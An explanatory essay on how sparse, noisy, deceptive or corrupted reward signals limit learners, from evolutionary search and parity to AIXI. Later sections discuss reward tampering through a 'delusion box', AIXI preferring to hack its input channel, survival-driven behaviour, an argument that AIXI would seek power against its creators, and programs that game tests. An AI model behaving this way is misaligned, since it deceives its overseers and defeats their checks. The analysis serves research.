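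With the sparse reward, which gives no information before success, the same algorithm needs only 1.7 × 10^12 trials. So for a learner that follows its score, a deceptive score is far worse than no score, and here it requires about 7 × 10^51 times as many trials.

Most of this damage comes from following the score. Although the score is wrong about every bit, it is as useful as a correct one to someone who suspects the error. The 2001 report by Droste and colleagues describes a trick by the computer scientist D. L. Whitley, in which the search tries each string along with its opposite, with all bits flipped. On this trap, the trick finds the answer in at most twice the time that a count of correct bits would take, or about 800 trials.

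The trick fails if the answer can be anywhere and the score only leads to a fixed false peak. The score then contains no information about the answer, so an optimal search, such as trying strings at random without repeats, needs 5.5 × 10^11 trials on average, as with the sparse reward. The (1+1) EA would still climb the false peak first, and jumping from there to an answer 20 bits away would take about 2 × 10^32 trials.

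Search algorithms can be made less vulnerable to deceptive scores by sometimes making large changes. Doerr lists several variants of the (1+1) EA that occasionally flip many bits at once. One of them needs at most about 2^n trials, multiplied by a constant and a modest power of n, on any function, so a deceptive score is not much worse for it than a sparse one.

### How much noise costs

A learner can average out noise if it can repeat its trials. Suppose two options have mean rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner tries both options N times, in pairs, and chooses the one with the higher average.

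Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent measurements lies far from its expected value. In the form that *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) gives, it covers errors in both directions, but here only an error in favour of the worse option matters, which removes a factor of 2. The difference within each pair lies between −1 and 1, so the chance of choosing the worse option is at most

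exp(−N · 0.01² / 2)

This falls to 5 percent when N is 2 · ln 20 / 0.01², or about 60,000 pairs.

That many pairs are enough for any distribution of rewards within the range, and some distributions need fewer. If each reward is a win or a loss at roughly even odds, the usual normal approximation gives about 13,500 pairs. In both calculations, a gap one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many pairs, so telling 0.500 from 0.501 would take 6 million under the general bound.

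In the noisy version of the 40-bit search, each additional correct bit raises the chance of winning by 0.025. The search makes about 400 comparisons. For a 95 percent chance that all of them are right, each may need up to 29,000 pairs of trials, or about 23 million trials in total. That is more than 50,000 times as many as without noise, but less than 1/20,000 of the number the best search needs with the sparse reward.

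A learner that does not average may lose this advantage. Doerr studies noise in which the learner sometimes receives the score of a slightly altered string instead of the one it proposed. He proves that the (1+1) EA still finishes in at most exponential time when the score counts correct bits, and on many similar scores, even if most evaluations are wrong. This rules out waits like the trap's 40^40, but blind search also takes exponential time. He also reports proofs by other researchers that simple evolutionary algorithms do take exponential time on several noisy problems.

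Averaging removes only errors that cancel out. If the error always raises the scores of the same strings, it can change which string scores highest, and more trials will then only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

### A score with the wrong maximum

Suppose the designer copied the target string incorrectly in three places. The (1+1) EA finds the miscopied string in about 400 trials and stays there. Its scores look just like those of a successful run, so nobody could discover the mistake from them.

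A longer search helps against deception, at least in theory, but not against misspecification. In the trap, the right string has the highest score, so a learner that reached it would keep it. A learner scored against the miscopied target would soon replace the right string, which scores 37 out of 40, with a worse string that scores higher.

The three wrong bits stay wrong if the score is unrefinable in the other sense, meaning that the designer cannot correct it, or if the designer can judge the result only by that same score. Otherwise, a designer who notices the wrong bits can correct the score and continue the search from there, and the remaining bits take at most about 200 trials.

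### Scores and labelled examples

Even an accurate score may leave out information that the learner needs. In the 2001 report, Droste and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest route between two places. Someone with a table of distances between n places can compute it in about n² steps. In the worst case, a learner that sees only the total length of each route it tries needs (n − 2)! trials, up to a constant factor. For 12 places, (n − 2)! is about 3.6 million.

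A learner can also have all the information it needs and still face a long computation. If a score on 40-bit strings is a sum of terms that each involve at most two bits, 822 well-chosen trials are enough to determine the entire function. But finding the maximum of such a function is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in all cases.

Parity is the standard example of how much the form of feedback matters. A hidden rule selects some of 40 input bits and labels an input 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A 40-bit string describes the rule, with a 1 for each selected bit, so there are again 2^40 candidate rules.

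Labelled examples make this rule easy to find, because each one gives a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three input bits instead of 40, let sᵢ be 1 if the label depends on bit i and 0 otherwise. The input 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, and 010 with label 0 gives s₂ = 0. So s₁ and s₃ are both 1, and the label depends on the first and third bits.

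The same method works for 40 bits. According to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Fifty random examples determine the rule with probability above 99.9 percent, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

Suppose the learner sees no examples and can only propose a rule and receive a score, the share of all inputs that the rule labels correctly. If the rule includes one bit too many, it gives the right label whenever that bit is 0, which is half the time. If several bits are wrongly included or left out, the rule is right whenever an even number of those bits are 1, which is also half the time. So every wrong rule scores exactly 50 percent, however close it is to the right one, and only the exact rule scores 100 percent. The reward is therefore sparse again, and trying one rule after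 another takes 5.5 × 10^11 trials on average.

Proposing functions that are not parity rules but agree slightly with many of them at once doesn't help the learner enough, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Correlation measures this agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^40 parity rules add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 of them. A learner that cannot detect smaller correlations therefore tests at most 10,000 rules per proposal and needs about 110 million proposals to cover them all.

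More precise scores would let a learner make fewer proposals, but they require more examples. Measuring a correlation to within 0.01, with a 5 percent chance of error, can take about 74,000 examples, and measuring it to within 0.001 can take a hundred times as many. A learner that saw the examples one by one would need about fifty.

### Learning from averages

Computer scientists state this limit in terms of statistical queries, which Kearns introduced to design learning algorithms that tolerate noise (Reyzin, 2020). The learner chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the average of that function over all inputs, to within a tolerance τ. A learner restricted to such queries provably needs either exponentially many of them or an exponentially small τ to learn parity.

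Many familiar methods satisfy this restriction. According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, local search, simulated annealing and the standard iterative methods of convex optimisation are statistical algorithms or have statistical versions. These methods may have access to individual examples, but use them only to estimate averages.

Learners that compare averages tolerate noisy labels much better than learners that use linear algebra. If a random 10 percent of the labels are wrong, every correlation with the labels shrinks to 80 percent of its former size. A learner that compares averages can allow for this, so the noise only slows it down. Linear algebra adds examples together, so the errors accumulate, and the sum of 20 such labels is right only 50.6 percent of the time. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*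 notes that a learner can therefore add only about log n examples before the result is close to a coin flip. Its algorithm for noisy parity takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is only a little better than exponential. Noise therefore removes most of the advantage of labelled examples in this problem.

The parity result also depends on the assumption in the calculation above that all inputs are equally common. If each bit is instead 1 only 10 percent of the time, a rule with one mistake is right on 90 percent of inputs and a rule with two mistakes on 82 percent, so the learner gets partial credit near the answer. It still gets very little further away. A rule with 20 mistakes scores 50.6 percent, and correcting one of them raises this by only 0.14 percentage points.

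### What selection can learn

Natural selection also works with averages. An organism survives or dies by its overall success, without separate feedback on what it should have done in each situation. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a theory of evolution on this observation in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism is a function from circumstances to responses, and an ideal function gives the best response in every circumstance. An organism's fitness is how well its responses agree with the ideal ones, on average over the circumstances it meets. Mutation produces variants, and selection prefers those with higher measured fitness. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class with a feasible number of organisms and generations.

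A simple rule such as "respond if conditions 3, 8 and 17 all hold" is evolvable, at least when all circumstances are equally common, because a variant that includes only some of these conditions is already better than chance. The rule "respond if an odd number of conditions 3, 8 and 17 hold" is a parity rule, and Valiant noted that the class of all parity rules is not evolvable even when all circumstances are equally common.

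In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner can efficiently learn it from correlational statistical queries, which ask only for the correlation between the label and a function the learner chooses. Every evolvable class can be learned this way because an organism's fitness is itself such a correlation. Proving the converse requires showing that selection can answer the learner's queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) describes one step of that proof, which replaces each numerical answer with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a correlation exceeds some threshold. The number of questions grows only with log(1/τ), where τ is the error allowed in the numerical answer. Selection can supply the yes-or-no answers because a variant survives only if its fitness is high enough. The paper also shows that the equivalence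 still holds if the ideal function changes slowly.

Feldman's theorem guarantees that, for every class a learner can learn in this way, some evolutionary process can also learn it. That process may need mutations designed for the purpose, so the theorem does not show that actual organisms, or a simple program like the (1+1) EA, would succeed.

The limits extend beyond parity. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reports Feldman's finding that linear separators are not even weakly evolvable when the process must work for every distribution of circumstances. A linear separator adds up weighted evidence and responds if the total passes a threshold, and it is easy to learn from labelled examples. Feldman also found that part of the difficulty comes from how fitness treats errors. A simple mutation algorithm can evolve linear separators for every distribution if the ideal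 rule leaves a clear margain around its threshold and fitness depends on the squared size of each error instead of only on the number of errors.

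## Would unlimited computation make up for a poor reward signal?

In Valiant's model, evolution learns only from fitness values. AIXI also receives an observation in every cycle, so it can learn how its environment works even when reward is rare. Its definition already assumes unlimited computation, so faster machines will not solve any problem that AIXI still has with a poor reward signal.

Unlimited computation can largely make up for a reward that is delayed or rare, as long as the agent can work out from its observations how to earn it. It cannot replace observations the agent never made or correct a reward that is wrong.

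### Learning chess from wins and losses

Hutter considers an agent that plays chess against a perfect opponent and learns only at the end of each game whether it has won, lost or drawn. An agent that already knew the rules, the opponent and the reward could calculate every game to its end and play perfectly. AIXI has to learn all of this, and a single game is too short because the only informative reward comes at the end, so Hutter assumes a long series of games.

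At first, AIXI makes many illegal moves. If each one loses the game at once, it soon learns which moves are legal, which covers most of the rules. It then learns which positions are lost and which positions lead to those, so it can put off defeat for longer and longer. Hutter considers it quite an achievement to last 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master. AIXI may still never have won a game by this point, but it may eventually win one by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the rules that checkmating the opponent brings a reward. Once it knows the complete rules, it can work out the best play without more practice, and Hutter expects it to beat every grandmaster from then on.

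In the last step, computation replaces feedback. As with Hutter's coded message, the instruction "play the best move under these rules" is short but slow to carry out. AIXI needs only enough information to find that instruction, while a learner that improves by trial and error needs feedback on its play at every level of skill.

Hutter calls this discussion "rather informal", and he proves no limit on the number of games. He also accepts that a complex game might take an unrealistic number of cycles to learn this way. The amount of information in the reward then limits how fast the agent can learn. A win, loss or draw conveys at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. If the agent loses 99 games out of 100 and wins one, each result conveys only 0.08 bits on average, because the agent could have predicted most of the results. At that rate, learning 1,000 bits of rules would take at least about 12,400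 games if the results were the only source of information.

Hutter proposes that a teacher judge every move. He recommends a standard that about half of the agent's moves meet, since a yes-or-no judgement conveys a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. Forty such judgements in a game convey up to 40 bits, about 500 times as much as the result alone. The teacher has to raise the standard as the agent improves, or nearly every move will count as good and the judgements will convey very little. Hutter also suggests starting with simpler games that contain parts of the real one, or showing the agent good moves.

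### Learning from examples

Showing the agent good moves is a form of supervised learning, and AIXI has no special mechanism for it. Hutter argues that AIXI would learn to use examples anyway. In his set-up, the environment sometimes presents a complete example, such as an object with its label, and sometimes an object with a question mark in place of the label. The agent answers in every cycle and earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right. In one illustration, the agent has to name the properties of 18 objects that differ in size, colour and shape.

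Let R be the rule that connects objects with labels. Any short program that predicts a long series of examples has to contain R in some form, so AIXI learns R by predicting its observations, whether or not it earns any reward. It needs reward only to learn that the question mark means it should use R to fill in the missing part. The program for this is short because it can reuse R, so reward has to supply only a small constant number of bits, however complex R is. Without examples, reward would have to supply all K(R) bits.

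Suppose, using invented figures, R takes 10,000 bits, each example conveys 50 bits, and the instruction for answering takes 20 bits. About 200 examples and a few dozen informative rewards would then be enough. An agent that learned from reward alone would need at least 10,000 answers, and probably many more, because most of its early answers would be wrong and each predictable failure conveys much less than a bit.

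Hutter does not offer this argument as a proof. His proven results are weak even for plain sequence prediction, where AIXI earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly. He can show only that each wrong guess eliminates at least one program, so his limit on the number of errors is of order 2^K, whereas the limit for Solomonoff's predictor is proportional to K. Hutter suspects that AIXI's errors also grow only in proportion to K, partly because he could not construct a sequence on which it does worse, but he says he has "only weak arguments" for this.

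### Planning to find out more

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent often sees only the result of the action it chose. The agent may therefore have to give up some reward to learn anything new. Hutter's example is a function f that assigns 1, 2, 3 or 4 to each of the points 0 and 1. The agent wants low values, and all 16 possible functions are equally likely.

A greedy agent picks the point with the lowest expected value for the next cycle. At first both points have an expected value of 2.5, so it could pick either. If it picks point 0 and finds that f(0) = 2, point 1 still has an expected value of 2.5, so the agent keeps picking point 0 forever and never finds out whether f(1) is 1.

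More computation would not help this agent, because it has already calculated its expected values correctly. It has to plan further ahead. Suppose n cycles remain after the first result. Staying at point 0 gives a total of 2n. Trying point 1 costs 2.5 on average in the next cycle, after which the agent can stay at the better of the two points. That point has a value of 1 with probability ¼ and of 2 otherwise, or 1.75 on average. The expected total is

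2.5 + 1.75 · (n − 1) = 1.75n + 0.75

which is lower than 2n whenever n is greater than 3. With 10 cycles left, trying the other point gives 18.25 instead of 20.

AIXI plans in this way. Hutter cites a proof that a version of AIXI for minimisation tests every point if there are finitely many points and the horizon is long enough. He knows of no rigorous results on how good its guesses are before it has tested them all.

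The horizon needed depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose it assigns probability 0.001 to f(1) being 1 and 0.999 to it being 3. The same calculation then favours trying point 1 only if more than 999 cycles remain. An agent that looks only 500 cycles ahead will never try point 1, so it will never learn whether f(1) is 1.

### One rewarded action among many

Exploration can also be worthwhile and still take too long. Suppose coin flips chose a 40-bit string, and the agent gets a reward only for guessing it exactly. AIXI would need about 5.5 × 10^11 trials on average, as many as any other optimal search.

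AIXI finds the rewarded string much sooner if the string has a short description, because it assigns simple strings higher probability and tries them first. There are fewer than 2^13, or 8,192, programs of at most 12 bits. If one of them prints the rewarded string, AIXI should find it within roughly that many trials, about 67 million times faster than a search in random order. But at most one 40-bit string in 134 million has a program that short, so this helps only if whoever set the problem chose a string with a pattern.

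Observations can have the same effect. If the agent's camera shows the string on a wall, the instruction "enter what is on the wall" is short, so AIXI can find it after few trials even if the string has no pattern.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In all these examples, an agent that takes a wrong action loses only a cycle or two. Hutter also describes a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and action 1 leads to a reward of 0. In the other, the effects of the two actions are reversed. Any agent that does not know which environment it is in can lose all its reward with its first action, and unlimited computation cannot help because the agent does not yet have any evidence to tell the two apart.

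Hutter thinks it unfair to blame an agent heavily for one uninformed decision, so he proposes counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. In the example, the agent makes at most one wrong decision, because all later actions are equally good. He calls an agent asymptotically optimal if the fraction of its decisions that are wrong tends to zero. In his 2003 treatise, he claimed without proof that AIXI achieves this in every environment "of relevance".

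In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, attribute this to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start collecting them while it still knows little and relies on its prior. If the prior makes some action look bad, the agent may never try it and so never find out that the prior was wrong.

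AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, and its estimate of the reward it will receive under its current policy converges to the true value. Its estimates for actions it does not take may not converge, so it may predict its own reward accurately but fail to discover that other actions would bring far more.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter constructed an extreme case. Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", provided that it earns at least a little reward. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as the universal prior ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

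ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is also a universal prior.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 percent sure that it is in ν. On a scale from 0 to 1, it therefore expects at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099, from deviating, even if ξ predicts a perfect reward. If it expects 0.02 from following π, it will keep following π, although another action might earn it 1 in every cycle.

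This agent makes no calculation error, because its action is the best one under its prior. More experience does not help either, since everything it experiences while following π fits both ν and ξ.

The dogmatic prior amounts to choosing a different universal machine, and for ε = 0.01 this machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run a program written for the original one. Even 8 extra bits raise Solomonoff's limit on the total squared prediction error by less than 3, but they can determine AIXI's behaviour forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no general invariance theorem for AIXI.

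A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance even on an easy task. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. Under a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI keeps earning an average of 1/3 per cycle, while random guesses would earn 1/2. But if AIXI looks only one cycle ahead, it learns to predict the sequence, because the threat of later punishment no longer affects its choices.

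Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. Its universal machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide, cycle by cycle, whether to swap the agent's two possible actions before the environment receives them. Since all patterns of swaps are equally likely, both actions always have the same expected result, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

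These results also weaken the sense in which AIXI is optimal. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI by definition gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. But the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another, and that with some machines a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every policy, because for any two policies that behave differently, some environment gives more reward to the first than to the second.

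Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and perhaps nobody would choose one. Nothing in their results suggests that an ordinary programming language would make AIXI dogmatic. But researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural. One could require short translators in both directions between a candidate machine and a reference machine, but somebody would have to choose the reference machine. Orseau's result is also older than the dogmatic prior and does not depend on it.

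### Where an agent does converge

An agent can converge to optimal behaviour if none of the environments it considers possible has permanent consequences. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem about ergodic Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent never loses access to any part of the environment for good. If an agent's prior contains only environments of this kind and its planning horizon grows without limit, its expected reward converges to the best attainable.

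AIXI can still fail to converge when its actual environment is ergodic, because its prior also includes environments with permanent punishment. A strong enough belief in one of these can keep AIXI from exploring, even where there is no such punishment. The theorem applies only if the designer rules out environments with permanent punishment beforehand.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent's expected reward can converge to the optimum in every computable environment. A weaker goal is for the average shortfall over all cycles so far to tend to zero, which allows exploration that loses reward as long as it becomes rare enough. Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent that adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian learner, achieves this goal for every choice of universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which an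 agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

Leike and Hutter doubt that the weaker goal is a good one. The shortfall compares the agent with the best it could still do from its present position. If it falls into a trap where every action earns 0 forever, the best it can do is 0, so it has no shortfall. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

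Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a proof that an agent which is asymptotically optimal in general environments, meaning it is sure to find the best behaviour in the long run, must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. With 4 possible actions, there are about a million sequences of 10 actions and about 10^12 of 20.

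Ebtekar and Cohen let trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs, do the exploring. At step t, their agent hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that grows slowly over time. At the millionth step, this probability is 1 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each step's reward count 10 percent less than the one before, the period lasts about 23 steps, so mentors are in control for nearly a fifth of the time. By the billionth step, their share has fallen to about 3 percent.

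The agent also believes that rewards can fall far below zero, although actual rewards never do. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected reward drops too low, it hands control to a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that among the first T steps, the number at which this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any positive ε. The share of such steps therefore approaches zero as T grows. But the theorem only compares the agent with its mentors, so it does not guarantee that the agent will find a much better way to act if none of them knows of one. The mentors supply information that the agent could not safely obtain by itself, even with unlimited computation.

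### A reward the agent can produce itself

So far the reward has been correct, and the difficulty has been learning how to earn it. More computation can make matters worse if the agent can change the signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents closely modeled on AIXI that can use a "delusion box" to change their own inputs as they like. The agent's program is also part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it.

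AIXI's formula adds up the rewards that arrive as input. If honest work earns 0.7 per cycle and the box can be set to deliver 1, setting the box scores higher under the formula, whatever happens in the rest of the world. A weak learner might never find out how the box works, but an agent with AIXI's abilities could predict its effect from observations. It would use the box as soon as the expected gain exceeded the reward lost in reaching it.

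Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, which seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions, or knowledge. They conclude that under reasonable circumstances the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive, meaning that it keeps its own program intact. This makes sense if the box already delivers the maximum reward, since the agent can then lose reward only by losing its program. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as expected. LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains that the box reduces the information the agent's inputs contain about its environment, so it is useless to an agent that wants this information.

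### Observed and true reward

A reward can also be false without any tampering by the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. They prove another no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that without assumptions about how the observed reward relates to the true one, every agent that sees only the observed reward does badly in some case.

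Suppose the robot can spend each of 100 cycles either in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or baking cakes, where it observes 0. These rewards may be true, or both may be false, so that baking is worth 1 and showering 0. If the robot spends s cycles in the shower, its regret (the reward it missed) is 100 − s in the first case and s in the second. Whatever s is, the regret is at least 50 in one of the two cases.

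More generally, if true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any kind of corruption is possible, every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its regrets in the two environments add up to the difference between the best and worst total reward it could have earned, so its regret is at least half that difference in one of them.

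Computation does not help with this. Both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged from the prior. For the same reason, no evidence could change the dogmatic agent's mind while it followed π, but that agent could have settled the question by deviating once. Here, no experiment with the observed reward can settle which hypothesis is true.

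The theorem no longer applies once a designer can rule out some kinds of corruption, for example by assuming a limit on the number of false rewards. Suppose that at most five of the robot's 100 possible activities give a false reward, and that 20 show the maximum reward. If the robot picks one of the 20 at random, it has at least a 75 percent chance of picking one that is truly best. (A robot that always picks the first on the list might pick a false one every time.) The robot could also use evidence that does not come through the faulty signal, such as a remark by its owner that showers are bad for it, but it then has to assume that the owner is reliable.

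AIXI as Hutter defined it could not make use of any such assumption, because its formula contains only the observed reward.

### A utility function instead of a reward

A designer could change this by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function they write down themselves. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, does this for a very broad class of functions. Their agent assigns a utility to each possible history of actions and percepts and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The percepts need not include any reward. Wyeth and Hutter are motivated partly by an argument that AIXI would seek power, even at the expense of its creators, whatever form of reward its creators gave it.

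Some utility functions have no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time t earns 1 − 1/t, which is 0.9 at time 10 and 0.99 at time 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Even unlimited computation cannot find a best policy here, because none exists. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that a best policy then always exists.

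Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how the agent should interpret environment programs that stop producing percepts. AIXI's prior has to include such programs, since no algorithm can find and remove them all. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies when the percepts stop. They suggest interpreting the stop instead as ignorance of what comes next, and having the agent assume the worst continuation.

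The choice of interpretation can change which action is best. In another example, action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but carries a 50 percent risk each time that the environment stops. Rewards at time t have a weight of 2^−t. If stopping means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 per cycle, the lowest in the example. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy. If rewards of 0 were possible, the two interpretations would agree.

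The pessimistic version also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate both the utility function and the prior from below, it can approximate the expected utility from below. AIXItl's proofs about its policies depend on this property. Under the death interpretation, the property generally fails when rewards can be negative.

A utility function of this kind still depends on what the agent observes. Alex Mennen similarly objected in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) that AIXI can optimise only its input and so would rather hack the input channel than make good things happen. If the designer gives a high utility to histories in which a camera shows a clean kitchen, putting a picture of one in front of the camera produces the same percepts. The designer could give a low utility to the actions that put the picture there, but would have to foresee them.

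Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world, so that utility depends on the state of the kitchen rather than on the camera image. This requires an accurate model. Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Unlimited computation would help the agent find an accurate model, at least where its observations are enough to distinguish one model from another. It would not determine which part of the model represents the kitchen, or how much a clean kitchen is worth.

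In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about his paper, Wyeth says that he does not imagine it is easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, and that the paper does not tackle that problem directly.

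## How does a weak reward signal multiply the cost of searching over programs?

Levin search needs a fast check that is never wrong, because it stops at the first program that passes, but it doesn't need a utility function for the whole world. Hutter's algorithm M relies on proofs instead. M doesn't help with poorly specified problems, as Hutter admits, because nobody can prove that a program meets a vague or incomplete specification.

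A reward signal is often a poor specification of this kind. How much it harms a search over programs depends on how often wrong programs earn the reward and whether partly right programs earn any.

### Wrong programs that pass

Suppose the right program has l bits. At most 2^l programs are that long or shorter, because no program is the beginning of another, and in the worst case the search tries all the others first. If the check passes each wrong program with probability 2^−k, the expected number of wrong programs that pass before the right one is about

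2^l · 2^−k = 2^(l−k)

Call k the discriminating power of the check, in bits. (This estimate is plain arithmetic and not a published theorem, and so are the other worked figures in this section that have no named source.)

With k = 20, only about one wrong program in a million passes the check. But a search for a 30-bit program may try about a billion candidates, so about 1,000 wrong ones may pass before the right one. Even if the right program is equally likely to come anywhere in the search order, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first to pass. With k = 40, the expected number of false passes is about 0.001, so the search almost always stops at the right program.

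Levin search may need an even better check, because it also runs some longer programs. If the 30-bit program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 2^40 steps to finish it, which is enough to run some 40-bit programs for one step each. Up to 2^40 programs could then print something before it finishes, so the check may need ten more bits. The number of bits the check needs is therefore closer to Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

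Each doubling of computer speed lets the search reach programs one bit longer, which doubles the number of wrong programs that can pass.

A second, slower check can still find the right program if it is exact. Suppose the fast check takes a microsecond per program and gets through about a billion programs in 18 minutes. If 1,000 programs pass and a person needs an hour to inspect each one, the inspection takes about six weeks of nonstop work. Ten more bits of discriminating power in the fast check would cut the inspection to an hour or two.

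Rejecting the right program does much less harm, because the phased search tries it again in the next phase with twice the budget. If the check rejects it one time in ten, independently each time, the search takes only about an eighth longer on average.

### False passes in program repair

Researchers have measured false passes in automatic program repair, where a system searches for a small change, or patch, that makes a faulty program pass all its tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) ran two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 defects in eight open-source applications, with 16 different sets of possible patches per defect.

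For 45 of the defects, none of the sets contained a correct patch, and for 15 of the other 24, no set contained more than one. Wrong patches that passed every test were far more common, typically hundreds to a thousand for each correct one. In the calculation above, a thousand false passes mean the check is about ten bits too weak. Only for the programming language PHP was the ratio lower, at tens to one. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP having about ten times as many tests as any other application.

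Larger sets of candidate patches contained correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer defects when they searched these sets. Testing the extra candidates took time, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the systems reached a correct one.

SPR and Prophet did fairly well anyway because they used information besides the tests. SPR ranks patches by hand-written rules, and Prophet ranks them by how closely they resemble successful patches written by people. Their standard sets contain correct patches for 19 defects. SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 of these, and Prophet's for 15, while four earlier systems managed only one or two. All these systems are at least ten years old, so the success rates are out of date.

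### How many tests are enough

A single test rarely has 20 or 40 bits of discriminating power, but many weak tests can add up to that. Suppose every wrong program fails a randomly chosen test with probability at least ε. If the tests are independent, a wrong program passes m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the next step: among N candidate programs, the chance that any wrong one passes all m tests is at most N · (1 − ε)^m. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

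m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

This is the Occam bound, named after the paper *Occam's razor* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1987). Since ln N is proportional to the length of the programs in bits, shorter programs need fewer tests.

For 30-bit programs, N is 2^30. If a wrong program fails each test 10 percent of the time and the designer accepts a 1 percent risk, the bound is 10 · (20.8 + 4.6), or about 254 tests. Each test adds about 0.15 bits of discriminating power, so a check with k = 20 is equivalent to about 130 tests, and a check with k = 40 is equivalent to about 260.

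"Wrong" here means failing at least 10 percent of the tests. A program that fails only 1 percent of them has an 8 percent chance of passing all 254. Ruling out such programs as well takes ten times as many tests, or about 2,540.

Weak tests also add to the computation. If each test exposes a wrong program 10 percent of the time, the search has to run about ten tests per candidate on average instead of one. At 1 percent, it has to run about 100. This factor multiplies the 2^l candidates that the search has to try anyway.

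A cleverer learner can't avoid most of the tests in general. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, prove that a learner which has to cope with any distribution of cases needs a number of examples at least proportional to

(1/ε) · (d + ln(1/δ))

Here d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the candidate programs can label in every possible way. For programs of l bits, d is at most l and can be much smaller.

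Some tests are much stronger than those in the example. In the parity problem with evenly distributed inputs, each labelled example contradicts a wrong rule half the time, which supplies a full bit of information. That is why about fifty examples were enough to single out one rule among 2^40.

### Programs that exploit the check

The Occam bound assumes the tests are independent. If the programs are deterministic, running the same test 254 times gives no more information than running it once. The bound also assumes that every wrong program has a real chance of failing each test. A program that exploits the check breaks this assumption.

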